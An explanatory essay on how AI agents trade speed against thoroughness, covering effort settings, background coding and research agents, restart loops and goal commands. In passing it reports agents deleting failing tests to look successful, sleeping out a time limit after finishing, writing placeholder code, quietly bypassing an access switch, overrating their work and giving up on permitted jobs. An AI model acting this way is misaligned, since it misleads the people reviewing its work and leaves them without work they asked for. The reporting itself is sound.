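The agent can take the developer's morning deadline for her web page into account only if someone tells it. Operators, the companies and developers who build products on a model, can speed up the work by choosing a faster model, lowering its effort setting, writing instructions that limit its work or setting a time limit. The company that makes the model can also train it to finish quickly.

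### Faster models and lower effort

OpenAI recommends the smaller models in its GPT-5.6 family for "latency-sensitive interactions", high-volume work and the repeated steps in an agent's task. It made a similar choice when it returned ChatGPT's free users to a fast default model. A smaller model may do less simply because it is less able, though the gap in ability can close quickly. OpenAI reports that its small GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.04% on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. GPT-5.5 had scored 84.36% three months earlier, at 25 times the cost.

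A lower effort setting makes the same model do less work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, the setting controls how hard the model thinks and "how willingly it calls tools". The effect on tools matters most for agents. An agent fixing a login bug at low effort might repair the login file and run the tests once, while at high effort it might also look for the same bug in neighboring files.

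In OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, the advice for choosing a level depends partly on how much a delay matters:

| Effort level | When OpenAI recommends it |
|---|---|
| None | Latency-critical tasks that need no reasoning or chains of tool calls, such as short voice replies and quick lookups |
| Low | Efficient reasoning, and work where speed matters but the model still has to plan or use tools |
| Medium (the default) | A balance of quality, reliability, latency and cost |
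| High | Complex agent tasks that need hard reasoning, where latency matters less |
| Extra high | The hardest asynchronous agent tasks, and tests of what the model can do |

OpenAI tells developers that an agent can work harder when nobody is waiting, but it also mentions cost, which still matters without a waiting user. More effort can make the work worse. OpenAI warns that it can lead to overthinking and unnecessary searching if the instructions conflict or the agent has no clear stopping point. It advises operators to raise the effort level only when their own tests show a gain that justifies the extra time and money. A sensible operator might therefore leave a background agent on medium effort.

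OpenAI has since extended the range of effort levels. *Using GPT-5.6* describes a "max" level for the hardest work and a "pro mode" for when quality matters more than latency and token use. With GPT-6, a program can change the effort level mid-conversation. A coding product that could tell when a developer had gone to lunch could raise the effort while she was away and lower it when she came back.

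These guides show what OpenAI recommends, but not what most operators choose. But OpenAI did follow similar reasoning in ChatGPT when it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time because users preferred faster responses.

### Instructions to do less

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with advice on "agentic eagerness", the balance between acting on its own initiative and waiting for guidance. By default, GPT-5 gathered information thoroughly before it acted. OpenAI gave developers two sample prompts for restraining it and one for making it more persistent:

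| | Mild restraint | Strict restraint | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Search in parallel, with one more round if the results conflict | Usually at most two tool calls | No stated limit |
| When to stop | When the agent can name the exact change to make, or about 70% of the best results point to one place | As soon as possible, even if the answer might not be fully correct | When the agent is sure it has solved the problem |
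| What to do if unsure | Search once more, then go ahead | Report the findings and open questions, and continue if the user agrees | Make the most reasonable assumption, continue, and record it for the user |

Suppose an operator gave the strict prompt to the agent with the failing login tests. Reading the login file and the test file would use up both tool calls, and the agent would have to act on what it had found or go back to the programmer. With the persistence prompt, it would keep going until the tests passed. The model is the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the strict version could easily underestimate what it can do.

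OpenAI said the restraining prompts were meant to limit tool calls that stray from the task and to minimize "latency to reach a final answer". The strict prompt also includes an explicit instruction to answer as quickly as possible. OpenAI said the persistence prompt was meant to give the model more autonomy and reduce its questions, and didn't mention whether a user was waiting.

Its advice on when an agent should ask permission is based on risk. A shopping agent should be much quicker to ask before using its payment tool than its search tool. Likewise, a coding agent should be more hesitant to delete a file than to search one. An operator who moves the shopping agent to the background could drop the limit of two tool calls, but would still have good reason to keep the check on payments.

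GPT-5's default thoroughness fits poorly with the claim that impatient users taught models to be brief. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, a short tip sheet, advised against firm commands such as "Be THOROUGH" because the model might overdo what it would do naturally. Cursor found that a prompt of this kind made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks when it already had enough information.

Cursor also had the opposite problem, with GPT-5 sometimes stopping on longer tasks to ask the user before acting. In response, Cursor explained in the prompt that users would see the agent's edits as proposed changes they could reject, so it should make the changes and almost never ask whether to go ahead. When users can easily reject an edit, a wrong guess does little harm, whether or not they are watching.

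OpenAI has changed its advice with each new model. For GPT-5.5, it suggested telling the agent to use the fewest useful rounds of tool calls, but not at the expense of correctness. For ordinary questions, the agent should start with one broad search and search again only for a good reason, such as a missing date or a request for a complete list. One sample prompt includes an instruction to satisfice by using "the minimum evidence sufficient to answer correctly".

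OpenAI also suggests that GPT-5.5 begin long tasks with a sentence or two about its first step, so the user sees text early.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI was more concerned about agents doing too much. Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, dates the new guide to 9 July. In the guide, OpenAI warned that the model can be "proactive and persistent" and recommended that operators define what each kind of request permits. An agent asked for a diagnosis should inspect the files and report, while one asked for a repair should make the change and test it without asking. Either should get confirmation before it buys or destroys anything, writes to an outside system or greatly widens the task. These limits make as much sense for a background agent as for one that a person watches.

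OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption, so it may stop when the user expected it to continue. The guide suggests a prompt that tells Astra not to settle for a "helpful enough" solution to save time, effort or tokens. Another prompt tells it to do all the work it already has permission for before it asks anything, so that the user's approval is the last step. With the second prompt, a developer who was asleep when a question arose would wake up to a nearly finished job.

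The second prompt also tells Astra not to add warnings or approval steps because of "hypothetical risk". An operator who copies it to avoid needless pauses may also remove useful ones.

### Telling an agent how long it has

An operator can also state a time limit in the prompt, but the model may not be able to follow it. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that a model learns from its training data how long tasks take people, and that a program can give it the current time. But the model can't observe its own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a powerful graphics processor and 20 seconds on a home computer.

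Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how long each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the work. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. Estimates from two small open models had no significant relation to the real times. In six longer tasks with tools, estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. GPT-4o's estimate afterwards was 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. A model that greatly overestimates its own running time might cut corners to meet a deadline it could easily have met.

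Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested whether models hurry as a deadline approaches. Two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job offer, including salary, signing bonus and start date. They had four, five or six minutes, and the program deducted time for each message as if someone were speaking it aloud. When the agents knew only the total time at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%). When they also saw the remaining time at every turn, they reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%).

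The agents could bargain, closing at least 98% of their deals when the limit was a number of messages instead of minutes. With the countdown, they made offers worth about the same as before and accepted them much more often, but about two thirds of those negotiations still ended without a deal. Sehgal and colleagues also found that a phrase expressing urgency could work better than a countdown, and that telling models to keep track of the time themselves helped some and hurt others.

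Those agents had no clock, but a coding agent can usually run a command to check the time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work on each for a "full" stated period, from one minute to 60 hours. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Each agent attempted every task at three durations.

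| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked to work 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over the shortest time requests in 79% of cases and stopped early on the longest in 89%, typically after about 30% of the requested time. On one chemistry question with a 75-second request, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. It adjusted more to the request on open-ended work. On one optimization problem, it worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 minutes when asked for 40, and 61 minutes when asked for 150.

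Even when Astra finished on time, it hadn't always worked for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 agent tasks that Astra finished on time. In 14, it had apparently completed the task and then run a command to sleep until the time was up. In another 24, it had gone back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

For nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent got the same score on its longest run as on its shortest, although the longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest. Scores rose for about a quarter of the tasks. In one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

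The experiment asked agents to fill a set period rather than beat a deadline, and it ran them all at maximum effort, so it is weak evidence of how well they would hurry for an impatient user. Still, agents that misjudge their own speed or largely ignore a stated duration are unlikely to have been weighing how much each extra minute matters to the person waiting. Operators probably made that judgment for them by setting an effort level or a limit on tool calls. Astra may be able to make more of that judgment itself if someone tells it how much time it has.

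### What training may have taught

AI companies train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt (called an episode), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a company gave no score to episodes still unfinished after an hour, the model could learn to submit something within the hour. A penalty for long answers could teach it to write less, and perhaps to reason less.

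Neither would necessarily have anything to do with impatient users. Training episodes run on expensive computers, and a company may cut them off to save money or to release a new model sooner. Even if a company published a time limit, we could not tell from the limit alone whether users' impatience was the reason for it.

Rohin Shah leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. In a June 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that companies would not run reinforcement learning on attempts lasting a year, but "maybe" on attempts lasting "a week or a month at most". The host, Wiblin, summarised this more firmly as "for now, we're running it over a week at most". Shah had stressed that he was giving his own opinions rather than Google's, so neither quote is an official account of how long the company's training attempts last.

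He was arguing that a model trained this way would probably learn to pursue a high score within the week, not plan to take over the world. His mention of weeks also bears on the question of impatience. Nobody sits at a screen for a week, so if companies run episodes that long, they are not cutting all of them to fit a user's patience. But a week is an upper limit, and the usual episode may be much shorter. If most last ten minutes, a model could still learn habits suited to ten minutes.

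OpenAI reports that its newer models write less. GPT-5.5 needs fewer reasoning tokens than its predecessors, and GPT-5.6 is more concise by default. In several tests, Astra got better results with far fewer tokens. OpenAI presents these as efficiency gains and doesn't attribute them in its guides to a penalty or to impatient users. The lower cost would be reason enough to want them. GPT-5.6 also became more concise while OpenAI was warning developers about its persistence. The two are compatible, since a model that uses fewer tokens at each step can take more steps for the same money.

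OpenAI did connect one trained habit to people watching. It wrote that regular updates give users a better experience when they follow a long run, so it had trained GPT-5 to give a plan at the start and report its progress. There is no suggestion that GPT-5 worked less as a result. Astra asks questions for a different reason. OpenAI designed it to be a better collaborator, and so to ask when the answer could materially change the result.

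Training might also teach agents to keep time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that agents learn this from tasks that reward following instructions about duration, but they didn't test the idea. They mention a September 2026 investigation of agents, believed to be from OpenAI's internal runs, that had tried to find out when their runs would end. If the investigation is right, at least some of those agents were working under a limit they couldn't see, but we can't tell from this whether the limit made them stop sooner.

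The evidence that latency shapes settings and prompts is much stronger, since OpenAI gives latency as a reason in its instructions to developers. An operator who moves an agent to the background can raise the effort level and remove the limit on tool calls right away.

Trained habits are harder to change. Fable usually stopped long before the end of the longest periods, although the prompt told it to work for the full time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, most of the difference between the two models remained, so Fable would probably keep the same pace when working in the background. That pace may be left over from training for people who were waiting, but it may equally reflect a sound judgement that the work was done, since for 62% of the tasks Fable's longest run scored no better or worse than its shortest.

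## How a background agent works without a waiting user

A programmer who watches an agent repair her login tests supplies facts the agent lacks, approves or refuses its commands, notices mistakes and judges the result. A background agent needs a substitute for each of these, and the choice of substitutes affects how much work it does before it returns to her.

### A coding task from request to pull request

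Suppose she finds the three failing tests at the end of the day and leaves them to the coding agent from GitHub, which runs a website where many companies keep their code. GitHub (2025) released the agent on 19 May and let developers assign it issues, which are written descriptions of bugs or wanted changes, as they would to a colleague. She writes an issue about the tests, assigns it to the agent and goes home.

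The issue has to contain whatever she would have told the agent along the way. For Routines, a form of Claude Code that can run on a schedule, Anthropic tells users to write a self-contained prompt that explains what success looks like. Some standing instructions can come from the project. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes AGENTS.md files, in which a team tells the agent which tests to run and which conventions to follow. GitHub's agent also reads related discussions on the site. But if some old customer accounts need an exception to the login rules and nobody has written that down, the agent can only guess.

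The agent then starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer on a cloud server), copies the project's code onto it and sets up what the code needs to run. Nelle and Robbins write in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that agents on a developer's own computer quickly conflict and compete with one another and with her for its resources. With separate machines, many agents can work in parallel, and they keep running when she shuts her laptop.

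The separate machine also partly replaces her approval. A Routine runs without permission prompts, so its owner decides beforehand which code, network addresses and outside services it can reach. By default it can change only its own branches, which are lines of work separate from the main code. GitHub's agent has a similar restriction and can reach only internet addresses on a trusted list.

Permission given in advance is less precise than permission given step by step. A new Routine includes all the services its owner has connected to Claude, such as Slack, unless she removes them, and the agent can use every tool in those services without asking. Its Slack messages and code changes go out under her name. She has in effect approved all of them in advance, whereas at the screen she could have approved one and refused the next.

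Tight restrictions can also end the work early. Willison (2025), in *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, describes asking an agent to make a text-formatting library run in an unusual environment. The first attempt failed because the agent had no internet access. He started again on his laptop with access, but the agent gave up halfway because compiling the code would take too long. Willison replied that he did not care how long it took. The agent continued and, after one more hint, succeeded.

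The agent said it stopped because of the job's length, although its user was in no hurry. A model that had learned to expect impatient users might behave like this. But this is a single anecdote, and the agent was running on its user's laptop. Users are more likely to be waiting for an agent there than for one in the cloud.

### When the agent's memory fills or its machine fails

On the cloud machine, the agent repeats the usual loop of model calls and tool runs. GitHub's agent regularly adds its changes to a draft pull request and logs its reasoning, so the programmer can check its progress. When Codex launched, users could watch it work in real time but could not correct it before it finished.

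Each file the agent reads and each test it runs adds text that the model must process. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. When the window fills, the program around the model can replace older text with a summary and continue. Osmani reports that a model's work gets worse well before the window is full, and that repeated summaries gradually drop parts of the original goal. For example, "Fix the three login tests without changing the password rules" might become "fix the login tests" after the second summary. A programmer who was watching could repeat the instruction about password rules.

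Without a waiting user, a background agent usually keeps its plan and a record of its progress in files on the machine, where it can reread them. Osmani writes that Anthropic found summaries insufficient for very long jobs. Its program instead ends the session and starts a new one from a structured handover file.

The machine may also fail. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software engineering, asked in mid-2026 how a team should move a running agent to another machine when the first one shuts down. A person waiting for a two-minute job can start it again. *Slow AI* (Nielsen, 2025) points out that losing everything ten minutes before the end of a 29-hour run is more serious. Osmani gives the example of an agent that hits an error after reading 200 documents in four hours. If it has saved nothing, it starts again from the first document. Anthropic's service for hosting agents avoids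 this by keeping a log of every step outside the machine, so that a new machine can read the log and carry on.

### Tests, review and notification

The agent tests its code before the programmer sees it. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the first cloud version of Codex, to run tests repeatedly until they pass. GitHub's agent runs the project's tests and linter, a program that flags suspicious code, before it submits a change.

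Cursor's agents can also use the software they build and record themselves doing so. Nelle and Robbins describe asking one to add links to source files on certain pages of Cursor's marketplace. The agent added them, then recorded itself clicking each link. To test the page, it had temporarily bypassed a switch that controlled access to it, and it restored the switch before handing in its work. The bypass was harmless and sensible enough, but a developer watching the agent could have questioned it at the time, while a reviewer who reads only the finished code would find no trace of it.

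Tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought of, and an agent may tamper with them. Osmani calls it "very common" for an agent to delete a failing test to make the results look good. Anthropic therefore instructs agents on long runs that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. Models also overrate their own work, so Osmani recommends having a separate agent evaluate it.

When GitHub's agent finishes, it tags the programmer for review, and she can leave comments asking for changes, which the agent acts on. If the project requires a review, she cannot approve the pull request herself because she requested it, so the work may have to wait for a second person. An agent can also finish without having done the job. Anthropic warns that a green status on a Routine means only that the session started and ended without a technical fault, so its owner has to open the run to check the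 result.

### What a research agent does differently

A research agent goes through similar steps, but it has no test to check whether its report is right. OpenAI's deep research agent asks clarifying questions before it starts, according to *Agents Go Deep*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, Citron (2024) explains that Google's agent shows the user a research plan to revise or approve. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a personalised report on the best commuter bike. A cyclist who has to carry the bike up four flights of stairs can mention this before the agent spends half an hour researching heavy electric models.

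The agent searches, reads, and uses what it has learned to choose the next search. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* explains that the model first divides the question into smaller tasks and decides which it can do at the same time. After each step, it looks for missing information and contradictions. A program saves the state that these tasks share, so the agent doesn't have to start over after one failure. The user can switch off the computer and get a notification when the report is ready.

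Although the user could do something else while the agent worked on the report, Google still lists the user's waiting time, along with computing, among the things it had to balance against thoroughness. Google doesn't say how much weight it gave waiting time, so we can't tell whether its agent stopped much sooner as a result.

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) charts the agent's success rate on expert-level tasks against the maximum number of tool calls it was allowed. OpenAI writes that the more the model browses and thinks about what it finds, the better it does. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the results measure how much a cap on tool calls reduces quality, which Chase described only from experience. Still, each report needed so much computing that OpenAI at first gave access only to Pro subscribers, with up to 100 queries a month. It later introduced a cheaper version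 based on a smaller model.

The finished report cites its sources, but the reader still has to check it against them. OpenAI warned that the agent could invent facts, struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and fail to convey how uncertain it was. Willison prefers to give agents questions about code, because a working program provides proof that written text can't. Yet he wasn't reviewing those reports in much detail either. He was starting two or three such projects a day, spending little time on each, and he kept the results in a separate place because he considered them "slop", his word for AI output published without human review.

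A year after launching deep research, OpenAI let users follow it as it worked and interrupt it with new instructions or sources. The questions it asked at the start had presumably not caught every misunderstanding.

### From agents that wait for a request to agents that start themselves

Cognition, a start-up, introduced its agent Devin well before most of its rivals had anything similar. Wu (2024) said in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that it could complete tasks independently for a person to review, or work alongside that person and accept feedback. Devin had its own isolated environment with a command line, an editor and a browser. Cognition tested it on a quarter of SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and requests from open-source projects. Devin resolved 13.86% of them without help, while the previous best was 1.96%. That was a big improvement, but users have little reason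 to leave an agent running overnight if it fails six times out of seven.

Later products came with some indication of how long they would take:

| Product | Launch | What the user does first | Running time given at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 12 March 2024 | Describes a task | None |
| Gemini Deep Research | 11 December 2024 | Asks a question, then revises or approves a plan | "A few minutes" |
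| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | Asks a question | 5 to 30 minutes |
| Codex in the cloud | 16 May 2025 | Types a request | 1 to 30 minutes |
| GitHub's coding agent | 19 May 2025 | Assigns an issue or types a request | None, though one customer spoke of "minutes" |
| Cursor's cloud agents, new version | 24 February 2026 | Sends a request from a computer, phone or Slack | One example of 45 minutes |

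On the day Codex came out, Willison (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Codex* that a run usually took about 8 to 10 minutes. None of these launches promised a run of several hours. The companies mostly promoted the agents as a way to free the user's attention. OpenAI's engineers gave Codex repetitive, well-defined jobs, such as renaming things and writing tests, that would otherwise have broken their concentration, and GitHub recommended its agent for work that was "time-consuming, but boring". Removing the waiting user did not immediately make agents work for much longer, perhaps because the models of early 2025 were weaker than today's.

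OpenAI used different models for background and interactive work. Codex in the cloud ran on a version of o3, OpenAI's larger and more capable reasoning model at the time. On the day it launched, OpenAI also released a version of the smaller o4-mini for Codex CLI, the tool that programmers use interactively in a terminal, and said it was optimised for "low-latency" questions and editing. OpenAI warned that handing a task to the cloud took longer than editing interactively and would take some getting used to.

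By 2026 Cursor's staff were giving agents larger jobs. Nelle and Robbins say they had stopped breaking tasks into small pieces and managing the agent through each one, and that cloud agents now produced more than 30% of the pull requests the company merged. This is Cursor's figure about its own product, and it counts pull requests regardless of size. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* presents the videos and logs that agents attach as a way to make reviewing quicker.

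Agents also no longer need a person to send the request. On 5 March 2026, Cursor's *Automations* announced agents that start on a schedule or when something happens in another service, and that can remember earlier runs. Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma described them as "always-on". For example, when a company's systems break down, an agent can start reading the server logs as soon as the alert goes out. The Hans India's *Cursor launches ‘Automations’ to let AI coding agents run tasks independently* reports comments that Cursor's engineers made to TechCrunch. Nelle said that people "aren't always initiating" and that the system calls them in at the right points. Josh Ma said that letting agents think harder and use more tokens to find difficult problems had been "really valuable". Ma's comment agrees with Chase's view that a background agent can do more work, although, like Chase's, it comes from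 someone who sells the product.

Anthropic released Routines on 14 April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A Routine might label new issues every weeknight and post a summary before the team arrives, or draft a repair whenever a monitoring system raises an alarm. Programmers have long scheduled scripts to run at night, but a script does the same thing each time, while in a Routine a model decides what to do with what it finds. *Building Around the Builders*, from the AI Central newsletter, argues that a developer who runs an agent interactively continuously checks what it reads and produces, and that scheduled runs remove this check.

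DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced an open-source prototype called "Super-agent" on 31 October 2026. Business Standard's *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) reports that it watches developers' group chats and suggests solutions without being asked. According to its manual, the agent should "take as little human attention as possible". Because nobody asked for a suggestion, nobody is waiting for one, but the agent also has to infer from the conversation what the developers want. They can easily ignore a bad suggestion, but a wrong guess would matter more if the agent went on to make the repair.

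### Nielsen's comparison with batch processing

Before people typed commands at a screen, they handed the data centre a stack of punched cards and came back the next morning for a printout. Nielsen used this method, called batch processing, in its last years in the 1970s and remembers it as highly unpleasant. He thinks agents that run for hours are bringing it back.

The comparison with punched cards fits the delay better than the instructions. Punched cards specified each operation, so the programmer knew roughly what the machine would do overnight, even if a mistyped card ruined the run. An agent gets a goal and chooses how to reach it, so the programmer with the failing tests may find in the morning that it has rewritten the tests, the login page or both. Nielsen therefore wants agents to report what they have concluded as well as what they have processed. A user who reads "Downloaded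 paper 245" learns only that the agent is busy, but if it reports that the first 50 papers contain three arguments against her hypothesis, she can decide whether it is on the right track.

His main proposal is a "run contract", which the agent shows before starting a long job. It gives a range for the running time, a limit on cost, the models the agent will use, a definition of "done", and what the agent won't do. In his example, a marketing team wants 1,500 versions of a newsletter in five languages. The contract estimates six to ten hours and caps spending at $220. It forbids the agent to email the drafts to customers and restricts it to one folder of style guides. The team might reply that 600 versions are enough, lower the cap to $150 and ask to see samples halfway through.

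This asks the user to make many of her decisions while she is still paying attention. But Nielsen also advises the agent not to wait for her to sign the contract. She may have turned to something else unless the contract appears within a second, so the agent should start work even if it might have to redo some steps. Only irreversible actions should wait for approval. That is reasonable when wasted computing is cheap, but a user who never reads the contract is still bound by its terms.

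Nielsen treats questions that come up later in much the same way. If the user is away, the agent should make a safe choice, record it and carry on, or ask a colleague the user has named. If no answer comes within a reasonable time, such as four hours on a working day, it should take the option with the least risk and cost. Nielsen considers waiting indefinitely the worst outcome. His agent would return to the user less often than one that a person watches, and would make more cautious choices in between. This depends on the agent recognising which choices are safe, and he offers no test of how well agents do that. His advice comes from long experience in interface design, not from experiments with long-running agents.

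### Why work that can wait costs less to serve

Nielsen also suggests offering users a lower price if they let a job wait until a quiet hour. An AI company needs enough machines for its busiest time of day, because people who ask a chatbot a question want the answer right away. At three in the morning, some of those machines may be idle. A job that can wait until then uses equipment the company is paying for anyway.

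When no user is waiting, a company can also use each machine more fully. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, from its memory. It can use one read for many users' requests at once, so processing requests in larger groups lowers the cost of each token. But each step then takes longer, and everyone's text arrives more slowly. In live chat, the company has to keep the groups small enough for text to appear at a comfortable speed, but it can use larger groups for a job that nobody will read until morning.

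In April 2024, OpenAI introduced a batch service that charged half the usual price for requests it could take up to 24 hours to answer. Anthropic and Google later introduced batch services at the same discount. These services suit large sets of separate questions better than agents, because an agent can't make its next request until it has the result of the last one. An agent that made 40 model calls in a row and waited the full 24 hours for each would take 40 days. OpenAI's flex processing, introduced in April 2025 at the same half price, fits agents better. It answers requests one at a time, but more slowly than usual, and sometimes rejects them when the system is busy.

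In the web page example, halving the price of computing roughly doubles the best length for a background run, so a discount for work that can wait adds to the effect of having no user waiting. Many developers won't get that discount, however, because they pay by subscription. Routines use up a Claude subscription in the same way as interactive sessions, so running them at night saves nothing.

### The cost of coming back

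A developer who does other work during a run still loses something by the delay, because she has to come back to the job. The web page example ignored this. Nielsen has returned to a finished Deep Research report after a day of other work and struggled to remember what he had wanted from it. He says that people take time to resume an interrupted task and make more mistakes when they do. He would have the agent show the returning user her original request, the decisions so far and the cost. If the agent needs an answer, it should also tell her what will happen if she doesn't give one.

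Suppose the developer needs ten minutes to remember the request, read the result and pick up her other work again when she comes back. At $100 an hour, that costs about $17. Watching a five-minute run would cost only $8, so she should watch it. Watching a 30-minute run would cost $50, so she should leave the agent to it and save $33. The two options cost the same when the run lasts ten minutes. A good summary or a short video may reduce the time she needs to come back, and then it makes sense to hand over even quick jobs. Cursor's staff, for example, gave a cloud agent the job of changing one label in a program.

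Mistakes also waste more time because the user finds them later. Nielsen once asked ChatGPT for a series of thumbnail images for a video. It took the phrase "thread the needle" from the script literally and began drawing needles. A set of ten could take half an hour, but the images appeared one at a time, so he checked about halfway through and stopped it. If the images had all arrived together at the end, he would have wasted the whole run.

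If the agent misreads one request in four, and a developer watching it would notice within three minutes, watching the 30-minute job costs about $51 on average. If she leaves the agent in the background, she discovers a mistake only at the end, and has to start the job again and come back a second time. This raises her average cost from $17 to about $22, including the computing for the repeated run, which is still much less than the cost of watching. But when the agent misreads the request, she gets the result at least half an hour late, or a day late if she doesn't look until the next morning.

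Nielsen expects people to accept poor work from an agent that has run for 20 hours rather than restart it and wait another 20. If the agent spent 15 hours collecting data and five analysing it badly, the product should let the user keep the data and repeat only the analysis.

When a background agent asks its user a question, she has to come back to the job, which adds a cost that hardly depends on how long the agent has worked. Answering might take a developer a minute, or $1.67 of her time, if she is at the screen, and cost ten times as much if she has to come back. Questions asked before she leaves are still cheap, which is a good reason for research agents to ask theirs at the start.

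Operators therefore have a reason besides speed to make background agents ask fewer questions once they are running. Asking less makes sense when an agent is choosing between two file names, since it can pick one and record the choice, but much less sense when it is missing a password. Stopping to ask for the password would cost the developer $17 and perhaps delay the work by a night, while an agent that searched other people's files for one could do far more damage.

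## What stops a background agent

Agents don't necessarily use the extra time when nobody is waiting. Willison's agent gave up on a job because compiling would take too long, though he was in no hurry, and Cursor complained that Claude Opus stopped early on long autonomous work. In the comments on *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one user of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 hadn't found a task it would work on for more than 20 minutes, even with a program that kept sending it back to work. These are anecdotes, and that user had only a few weeks of practice. Still, they suggest that users' impatience wasn't the main thing holding agents back, since some programmers had to write programs to keep agents going after users left the screen.

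### Restart loops

Geoffrey Huntley, an Australian software developer, wrote the best-known of these programs in about May 2025 and named it Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum, the dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form, Huntley writes in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, it is a single line of code. It gives Claude Code a file of instructions and starts Claude again with the same file whenever it stops, with no condition for ending.

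In each round, Huntley's agent picks the most important item from a to-do file, does that one thing, runs the tests and updates the file. Every round begins with an empty context window, because Huntley found that results got worse as the window filled. So the restarts deal with the model's limited memory as well as its tendency to stop.

VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from 'The Simpsons' to the biggest name* traces the idea to Huntley's frustration that a person had to review and prompt the agent again after every error. In that account, the user held the agent back by replying slowly rather than by being in a hurry, since a stopped agent can do nothing until someone types "continue".

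Huntley also complains that Claude tends to write minimal code and placeholders, which compile but don't do the job. One of his prompts demands full implementations in capital letters. He blames training that rewards models for code that compiles. He didn't test this, but if he is right, Claude would cut its work short even if users were patient.

He didn't leave Ralph unattended either. While it built a new programming language, he watched its output for bad habits and often threw away its to-do list. Some mornings he woke to code that wouldn't compile. After a month, he noticed that his own specification defined one keyword in two opposing ways. The loop had kept the agent working from that specification, which wasted a lot of time.

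Anthropic released its own version as a plugin for Claude Code in late 2025. The user and Claude agreed on a phrase, such as "COMPLETE", and the plugin sent Claude back to work until it wrote the phrase. The plugin's instructions, quoted in the LessWrong post, forbade Claude to write it falsely, even if it believed that it was stuck or that the task was impossible. If the task was impossible and the user had set no limit on the number of rounds, Claude could not stop without breaking that rule.

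A company could train a model not to stop early. Any user can get much the same outward behavior in a minute by writing a loop that restarts the agent when it stops.

### How the goal command works

According to *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI built a restart loop into Codex on 30 April 2026 as an experimental command, /goal. OpenAI released it generally on 21 May and said it could keep Codex working "even across hours or days", according to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026). Claude Code got a command of the same name in May.

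Suppose the programmer with the failing login tests uses Claude Code. In Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the procedure goes like this:

1. She types /goal and a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". Claude treats the condition as its instructions and starts work.

2. Claude works through an ordinary turn and stops when it thinks it has finished.

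3. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which answers "not yet met", "met" or "impossible" and gives a short reason.

4. If the answer is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn with the reason as guidance. Otherwise the goal ends and she gets control back.

If Claude repairs two of the three tests and reports good progress, the small model can detect the remaining failure in the test output and send Claude back to work. Without the goal, Claude would have stopped there and waited for her.

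Setting a goal doesn't change the agent's permissions, so in manual mode an overnight run could stall at the first request for approval. Anthropic tells people who want to leave a goal unattended to use automatic mode.

Codex starts another turn if the goal is still active and within its budget and the user hasn't typed anything. It adds a hidden message, reproduced in 60ke's Chinese-language analysis of the source code, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*. In the message, OpenAI tells the agent to keep the whole objective, not to redefine success around an easier task, and to treat the goal as unfinished until it has checked the current state of the work.

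A goal can end, or stop for a while, in several ways:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The small model finds the condition met | The working model marks the goal complete after checking the evidence |
| Blocked | The small model judges the condition impossible | The working model has met the same obstacle in at least three turns in a row |
| Paused | The account reaches a usage limit, or three automatic retries fail | The user pauses or interrupts the run |
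| Budget spent | A turn or time limit in the condition runs out, or the account has no credit left | The agent summarises its progress and names the next step |

### Who decides that the work is finished

In Claude Code, a separate small model judges the work, which is a sensible precaution because models tend to overrate their own work. But the small model can't run commands or open files, and it sees only the conversation. If Claude wrote "all tests pass" without running them, the small model would have little other evidence. Anthropic therefore advises users to specify the check as well as the result, for example by requiring the output of the test command.

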